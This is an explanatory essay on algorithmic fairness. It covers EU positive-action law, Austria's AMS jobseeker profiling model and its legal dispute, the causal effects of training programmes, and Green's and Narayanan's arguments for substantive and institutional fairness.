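Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2021), in *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, argue that EU law aims at substantive equality and that many fairness criteria work against this aim. They call a criterion "bias preserving" if a model that reproduced its labels without error would always satisfy it, because a model can then meet the criterion by repeating whatever inequality the labels contain. Equalized odds and equal true positive rates are bias preserving. Demographic parity is "bias transforming", because a model that perfectly copied unequal labels would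 violate it. They conclude that anyone who uses a bias-preserving criterion to make decisions about people should have to justify accepting the existing inequality.

Hardt and colleagues had presented the same property as an advantage, because they wanted a criterion that never penalised perfect prediction. Which side is right depends on the label. If the label is a recruiter's past decision, there is no reason to protect perfect prediction. If it is a sound measure of who can do the job, a criterion that preserves the label preserves real differences in qualifications, as a supporter of the formal ideal would want. The classification is a useful warning, but it is based on a criterion's mathematical form, so it can't show whether a particular label is biased. A bias-transforming criterion also doesn't guarantee a fair result, as the army's quota showed.

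According to Weerts and colleagues, Wachter and colleagues suggest that in fields such as employment, where discrimination is pervasive and well documented, failing to intervene should be enough to raise a presumption of discrimination. The employer would then have to defend its decision to do nothing.

### When a correction counts as positive action

An employer who does intervene faces a different legal risk. EU countries may permit "positive action", which ranges from outreach and training to quotas, but the EU's Court of Justice treats preferences in hiring as a narrow exception to equal treatment. Weerts and colleagues use four cases to explain the limits.

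| Case | Policy | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| *Kalanke* (1995) | An equally qualified woman automatically gets the post where women are underrepresented | Unlawful |
| *Marschall* (1997) | The same preference, unless reasons specific to a male candidate tip the balance | Lawful |
| *Abrahamsson* (2000) | A sufficiently qualified woman gets the post over a better-qualified man | Unlawful |
| *Badeck* (2000) | Minimum shares of women, linked to their share of graduates and students in each field, with an individual assessment of every candidate | Lawful |

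So qualifications must come first, and a preference can only break ties. Most automatic corrections would fail this test. Hardt and colleagues' method, for example, sets a separate threshold for each group, so a man and a woman with the same score can get different decisions. Whenever base rates differ and the model is imperfect, any method of enforcing equalized odds has this effect on some candidates, and Weerts and colleagues call the result a hidden quota. The Court of Justice could therefore object to how a selector has to achieve equalized odds, even though Wachter and colleagues may find the criterion too weak because it accepts the labels.

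A narrow version might be lawful, in which an employer treats scores within 0.05 of each other as equal and prefers the underrepresented group inside that band. A woman who scored 0.90 could then get a job ahead of a man who scored 0.92. A person would still have to consider each candidate's circumstances and be able to reverse the preference. Weerts and colleagues doubt that judges could easily tell whether candidates inside such a band are equally qualified, because scores look more precise than they are.

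Weerts and colleagues mainly argue that many corrections are not positive action. If past recruiters underrated women, a model trained on their decisions gives men an unfair advantage, and removing that advantage prevents discrimination without favouring anyone. The same applies to correcting a model that predicts less accurately for a minority. They cite Breeze, a dating app that asked the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights whether it could adjust its algorithm to recommend dark-skinned and non-Dutch users as often as others. The institute replied that this would not be preferential treatment, and that Breeze was obliged to act.

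It can be hard to tell where prevention ends and positive action begins. In the earlier example, recruiters hired 40 of 50 qualified applicants from group 0 and 20 of 50 from group 1. Suppose instead that worse schooling had left only 30 people in group 1 qualified. A model that selected 50 from group 0 and 30 from group 1 would only correct the recruiters' mistakes. Selecting 50 from each would mean taking 20 unqualified people, which *Abrahamsson* rules out. But an employer who sees only the records of past hiring can't tell whether 30 or 50 people in group 1 were qualified without outside evidence about how the labels arose, as at the hospital.

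The Court of Justice has been more lenient about outreach and vocational training, which give people a better chance to qualify. This fits the argument for acting on developmental opportunities before the final contest, but EU law generally permits positive action without requiring employers to take it. Weerts and colleagues propose replacing the duty to refrain from discriminating with a duty to take active steps against discrimination. A developer whose label is associated with a protected characteristic would have to justify using it before any rejected applicant had to prove that the label was biased.

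## The Austrian jobseeker model: predicting disadvantage to ration help

Austria's public employment service, the Arbeitsmarktservice (AMS), pays for training courses but can't afford them for every unemployed person. In October 2018 it announced a statistical model, which Austrians came to call the "AMS algorithm", that would help decide who got them. Training helps people acquire qualifications before employers choose among candidates, so the model would have distributed the developmental opportunity that substantive equality requires.

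### How the model scores a jobseeker

The research company Synthesis Forschung built the model, and *Das AMS-Arbeitsmarktchancen-Modell* (Holl, Kernbeiß and Wagner-Pinter, 2018) describes it. The model makes a short-term prediction, the chance that a person will have at least 90 days of unsubsidised work in the next seven months, and a long-term one, the chance of at least 180 days in the next two years. The inputs are sex, age group, citizenship, education, health impairments, care duties, type of occupation, the local job market, and the person's record of work, unemployment and AMS programmes over the previous four years.

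Holl and colleagues published one equation as an illustration. It estimates the short-term chance of employment at the start of unemployment for people with complete records. The reference person is an Austrian man under 30 who left school at the minimum age, has worked steadily in services and lives in a district with a good job market. He starts with a total of x = 0.10, which the formula 1/(1 + e^(−x)) converts to a 52% chance. Other characteristics raise or lower the total.

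| Change from the reference person | Effect on the total | New chance |
|---|---|---|
| Woman | −0.14 | 49% |
| Woman with care duties | −0.14 and −0.15 | 45% |
| Aged 50 or over | −0.70 | 35% |
| Health impairment | −0.67 | 36% |
| In work for less than 75% of the previous four years | −0.74 | 35% |
| District with the worst job market | −0.83 | 33% |
| Completed apprenticeship | +0.28 | 59% |

The effects accumulate, so a woman over 50 with a health impairment has a chance of only 20%.

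The two predictions sort people into three categories. *Statistical Profiling as a Targeting Tool* (Eppel, Huemer and colleagues, 2025) describes the support the AMS planned for each.

| Category | Rule | Planned support |
|---|---|---|
| High prospects | Short-term chance above 66% | Limited help and no costly training or subsidised jobs |
| Medium prospects | Everyone else | The most intensive counselling and full access to training and subsidised jobs |
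| Low prospects | Long-term chance below 25% | Mainly voluntary, cheaper counselling at an outside centre |

People under 25 who scored low would count as medium, because Austria guarantees training for many young people. Advisers could also overrule the model.

Because the medium category got the most help, a lower score could be an advantage. Earlier short spells of unemployment raise the score, perhaps because they are typical of seasonal workers who soon find work again. A man who matches the reference person except for one such spell scores 68%, which puts him in the high category. A woman with the same record scores 65%, which puts her in the medium category, so she would get full access to training and he would not. Near the lower threshold, a similar deduction could move a woman into the low category, and she would lose that access.

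Among people with complete records who had just become unemployed, the model classed 39% of men and 21% of women as having high prospects, and 3% of men and 5% of women as having low prospects. The remaining 58% of men and 74% of women were in the category with the most support. The plan was worse for other disadvantaged people. Eppel and colleagues' reconstruction of the categories found that the low-prospects category included many older people, people in poor health and people with little education. Almost two-thirds of its members were long-term unemployed.

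### How accurate the predictions were

Holl and colleagues report the share of predictions that came true in the high and low categories.

| People with complete records | Share in the low category | Share of those predictions that were right |
|---|---|---|
| At the start of unemployment | 4% | 85% |
| After 12 months | 45% | 88% |
| After 24 months | 65% | 91% |

At the start of unemployment, 80% of predictions for the high category were right. The first row covers 440,000 cases, so about 2,600 of the roughly 17,600 in the low category found more work than the model predicted.

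These figures don't show how many people the model should have put in a category but didn't. *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* (Allhutter, Cech and colleagues, 2020) points out that a category can grow or shrink while its share of correct predictions stays the same. There are no figures for the medium category. The AMS later said it had chosen the thresholds so that most mistakes would fall there. That choice makes sense, since people in the medium category kept full support.

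### The agency's defence and its critics

The AMS said that the model captured the "harsh reality" of the labour market. The model counted care duties only for women because, in the AMS's data, they made little difference to men's prospects. The AMS also told Austria's equal treatment ombud that a person's employment record mattered most, and that the agency already used the model's characteristics to define target groups for its programmes.

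In a leaflet on explaining the model to clients, the AMS said it expected better results from the money it spent. Outside centres would take over intensive support for people with low prospects, giving AMS advisers more time for people with medium prospects and for finding people jobs. The AMS described the score as a "second opinion" and said that advisers' estimates of clients' prospects had been more pessimistic than the model's.

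The defence is reasonable as a claim about prediction. If employers avoid hiring women over 50, an accurate forecast has to reflect that. But the forecast's accuracy doesn't justify giving less training to people whom employers avoid.

Allhutter and colleagues also criticise the model's categories, which reduce health to a yes or no and all occupations to two groups. A birthday can lower someone's score by moving them into another age band. The AMS could have used data on how employers recruit, but nearly all the inputs describe the jobseeker, which makes unemployment look like a personal failing. Busy advisers might not have corrected the model. In Poland, advisers hardly ever changed the category that a similar system suggested.

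Better data could fix some of these faults, but even a perfect forecast would leave open who should get the training.

### The legal dispute

The AMS began testing the model in November 2018 and planned to introduce it nationwide in 2021. In August 2020 Austria's data protection authority blocked it for lack of a sufficient legal basis. The Federal Administrative Court overturned that decision, but the Supreme Administrative Court sent the case back to establish whether the scores would largely determine advisers' decisions. If so, the AMS would need a specific law.

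The Federal Administrative Court ruled for the AMS again on 1 September 2025, according to Eurofound. PPC Land reports that the court relied on the fact that advisers interviewed each jobseeker before assessing them, were trained to make their own assessments and could correct the score. But the AMS had already had to delete the data, and VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* describes the project as definitively dead. The dispute was about data protection and who made the decision, so it didn't settle whether the plan to concentrate help on the medium category was fair.

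### Who should get the training places

Much depends on how a prediction is used. Suppose, for example, that the AMS has 100 training places and 400 jobseekers who are equally talented and ambitious. The 200 from comfortable families have medium prospects, and the 200 from poor families have low prospects.

| Jobseekers | Number | Chance of work without training | Chance of work with training |
|---|---|---|---|
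| Medium prospects, outdated skills | 50 | 50% | 90% |
| Medium prospects, others | 150 | 50% | 58% |
| Low prospects, no trade | 50 | 20% | 60% |
| Low prospects, others | 150 | 20% | 20% |

A model that perfectly predicts each person's chance of finding work without training gives everyone a score of 50% or 20%. It can't distinguish people within a category, so if the AMS gives all the places to one category, it has to choose people from that category by lottery.

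| Who gets the 100 places | Medium group in work | Low group in work | Gap between the groups | Total in work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100 (50%) | 40 (20%) | 30 points | 140 |
| Medium group, by lottery | 116 (58%) | 40 (20%) | 38 points | 156 |
| Low group, by lottery | 100 (50%) | 50 (25%) | 25 points | 150 |
| The 100 people who gain most | 120 (60%) | 60 (30%) | 30 points | 180 |

The predictions are the same in every row, so an audit of the scores would give the same result each time. But training the medium group widens the gap between equally talented people, while training the low group narrows it.

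Giving places to the people who gain most puts far more people in work but leaves the gap unchanged. Rawls's fair equality of opportunity favours the lottery for the low group, because it concerns the gap. Someone who cares more about how well the worst off do would choose the last row, where the worst off have a 30% chance of work instead of 25%. The AMS could narrow the gap to 20 points by training only the 50 people in the low group who would benefit, but leaving the other 50 places empty would help nobody.

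### Predicting who will benefit

The last row requires information that a forecast of employment doesn't contain. Let Y₁ = 1 if a person would find work with training and Y₀ = 1 if they would find work without it. For people with characteristics X, the benefit of training is

P(Y₁ = 1 | X) − P(Y₀ = 1 | X)

Each person either gets the training or doesn't, so nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person. The AMS's published equation estimates how often past clients found work, not how much a course would have changed their chances.

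Reading the equation's coefficients as effects is a mistake. Having taken a training course in the previous four years lowers the total by 0.21, so the man with one short spell of unemployment would have a 63% chance instead of 68% if he had taken a course during it. Advisers may send people to courses when they already expect them to struggle, so the lower figure doesn't mean that the course harmed him.

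Narayanan gives the example of two students who are equally likely to drop out of university, one because of poor grades and the other to start a company. Tutoring would help only the first, so a university that wants to use its tutors well has to predict the effect of tutoring and not just the risk of dropping out.

Eppel and colleagues estimated such effects for Austria. The AMS's own scores weren't available, so they built a close copy of the model and applied it to people who were unemployed between 2014 and 2017, before the AMS had any scores to act on. They matched each person who entered a programme with up to four similar people who had been unemployed for about as long but didn't enter one that month. The table shows the difference between the two groups in the share with unsubsidised jobs three years later.

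| Programme | Medium prospects | Low prospects |
|---|---|---|
| Training commissioned by the AMS | +4.5 points | +2.3 points |
| Subsidies for other courses | +5.7 points | +6.5 points |
| Temporary jobs in public and non-profit organisations | +4.4 points | +5.6 points |
| Wage subsidies, if employers would have created none of the jobs without them | +18.3 points | +23.9 points |
| Wage subsidies, if employers would have created all of the jobs anyway | +1.0 point | 0.0 points |

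The AMS had assumed that costly programmes did little for people with low prospects. Eppel and colleagues conclude that moving resources to the medium category would not bring the expected gains, and that the most disadvantaged should remain the priority. The evidence is strongest for temporary jobs. Wage subsidies also helped the low group more, assuming that employers would have created about half of the subsidised jobs anyway, as an earlier study suggested.

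But the exception, commissioned training, was by far the largest of the four programmes, and it had about twice the effect on people with medium prospects. The AMS's plan might therefore have put more people in work through training, although it would have widened the gap between the groups. A full comparison would also have to include what each place costs.

Matching can give misleading estimates if advisers chose people for reasons missing from the records, such as motivation. Assigning some of the places by lottery would avoid this cheaply. The effects also varied widely within each category, so three categories are too few to target help well.

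Assigning people to programmes by estimated benefit can work better than relying on advisers' judgement. Eppel and colleagues cite a Swiss study in which caseworkers' choices led to about the same employment rates as random assignment, while assignment by estimated effects did significantly better. But these estimates can reflect injustice. If employers refuse to hire people over 50 even after training, the benefit of training them really is small, and an agency that goes by benefit alone will train someone else.

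### Models that change the people they score

A model used to decide who gets training also affects who later finds work. Suppose a group of older jobseekers each have a 22% chance of finding lasting work without training and a 30% chance with it, and half of them get training. The group's overall rate is 26%, just above the threshold for the low category. A bad year lowers the rate to 24%, so an updated model puts the group in the low category, and the AMS stops training them. When the economy recovers, only 22% find work, so they stay in the low category.

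Each classification is accurate given the help that comes with it. Withdrawing the training raises the share of the group for whom the prediction of failure is correct from 74% to 78%. Allhutter and colleagues warn that the AMS's model could have made its own predictions come true in this way. They quote Austria's Ombudsman Board, which observed that if predictions of low prospects kept coming true, the AMS's help had not improved those people's prospects.

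The effects could also carry over from one spell of unemployment to the next. If the man with a 68% chance had been out of work for more than 180 days during his earlier spell, his predicted chance would have been 49%. Someone who stays unemployed longer because they were refused training would therefore score lower next time. Conversely, training that leads to steady work improves the record that later models use.

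The AMS never introduced the model nationwide, so nobody could observe how strong these effects would be in Austria. Advisers might have overruled the model, and the outside counselling might have worked. The AMS could have tested for the problem by continuing to offer full support to a random sample of people in the low category.

Pretrial detention is a better-documented case. Ben Green's *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* cites research which found that detaining defendants before trial makes them more likely to be convicted and less likely to find work. Detention prevents some crime in the short term but makes defendants more likely to offend later, so it does not reduce crime overall. A high risk score that leads to detention can therefore help create the risk it predicts.

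### From formal to substantive algorithmic fairness

Green mainly argues that computer scientists look for unfairness in the wrong place. He calls the usual approach "formal algorithmic fairness" because it examines a single decision and treats everything around it as fixed. Even a perfectly accurate risk score would lead courts to detain a larger share of Black defendants as long as past and present discrimination exposes more of them to conditions that lead to crime.

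His alternative, "substantive algorithmic fairness", has three steps:

1. Ask whether the differences between groups reflect a social hierarchy, and whether the decision makes that hierarchy worse.
2. If so, look for reforms that reduce the differences before the decision (the "relational response") or reduce the harm that follows from it (the "structural response").
3. Only then ask whether an algorithm would help with those reforms.

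If the answer to both questions in the first step is no, Green thinks the ordinary statistical methods are appropriate. Otherwise he looks for wider reforms. For pretrial detention, a relational response could be to improve access to education and housing, and a structural one could be to offer high-risk defendants support instead of jailing them. Algorithms could help by identifying people whose criminal records can be cleared.

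Green uses "substantive equality" to mean the absence of social hierarchies in which some groups dominate others. This differs from Rawls's principle, but both concern more than the moment of selection. Green's structural response draws on Fishkin's idea of opening more routes to success.

In Austria, a relational response might be to enforce the law against age discrimination or provide more child care. A structural response would be to give more help to jobseekers with low scores. Most countries that profile jobseekers already use their models as early warnings of long-term unemployment, and Eppel and colleagues describe Austria's focus on the medium category as unique. Calling a response "support" is not enough, since the AMS also planned support for the low category, but of a cheaper kind.

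Green's reforms would make the conflict between calibration and equal error rates less harmful, and might eventually remove the group differences that cause it. His claim that his approach escapes the conflict is too strong, because the theorems still apply wherever groups differ and predictions are imperfect. Until those differences are gone, courts and employment services still have to decide how to treat current defendants and jobseekers.

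### Fairness as a property of institutions

Narayanan goes further and argues that calling an algorithm fair or unfair based only on its statistics is a category error. The whole "algorithmic bureaucracy" matters, including the goals that officials set, the policies they adopt and the staff who apply them. He cites a study of Kentucky, where white defendants gained more than Black defendants after courts introduced risk scores. This happened because judges in mostly white rural counties became more lenient than judges in racially mixed cities, not because of the scores themselves. Within each county, Black and white defendants benefited about equally.

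Someone auditing only the model would also miss options open to the whole institution, such as spending less on prediction and more on training places. Suppose an agency can fund 100 places, and allocating them by lottery raises each person's chance of work by 10 percentage points on average. A better model would increase this gain to 12 points but cost as much as 20 places. The lottery would put ten more people in work (100 × 0.10), and the better model fewer than ten (80 × 0.12 = 9.6). But in the earlier example, knowing who would benefit raised the average gain to 40 points, which would easily have justified the cost.

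Narayanan also thinks the public should decide how far an institution must go to make up for past injustice, since no fairness formula can settle this. In Austria, the AMS chose the periods over which the model measured success, and the Ombudsman Board criticised it for not explaining that choice.

### The need for a rule

Even after reform, an institution must decide individual cases. With 100 training places and 400 jobseekers, the AMS must choose by some rule, even if the rule is a lottery or an adviser's judgement. Without the model, the advisers whom the AMS considered too pessimistic would still have made the choice. A model's unfairness is not enough reason to reject it, because the alternative may be worse.

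Narayanan and Green accept much of this. Narayanan's textbook treats statistical criteria as ways to find possible discrimination, never as constraints that a model must satisfy. He also credits campaigners with getting several companies and public bodies to change biased systems.

A written rule is also easier to challenge. Narayanan observes that officials in traditional bureaucracies rarely state their goals separately from their policies, while anyone who builds a model has to specify its goal. Austrians could object to the deduction for women because Synthesis Forschung had published it, but they would have found it much harder to challenge an adviser who quietly expected less of women.
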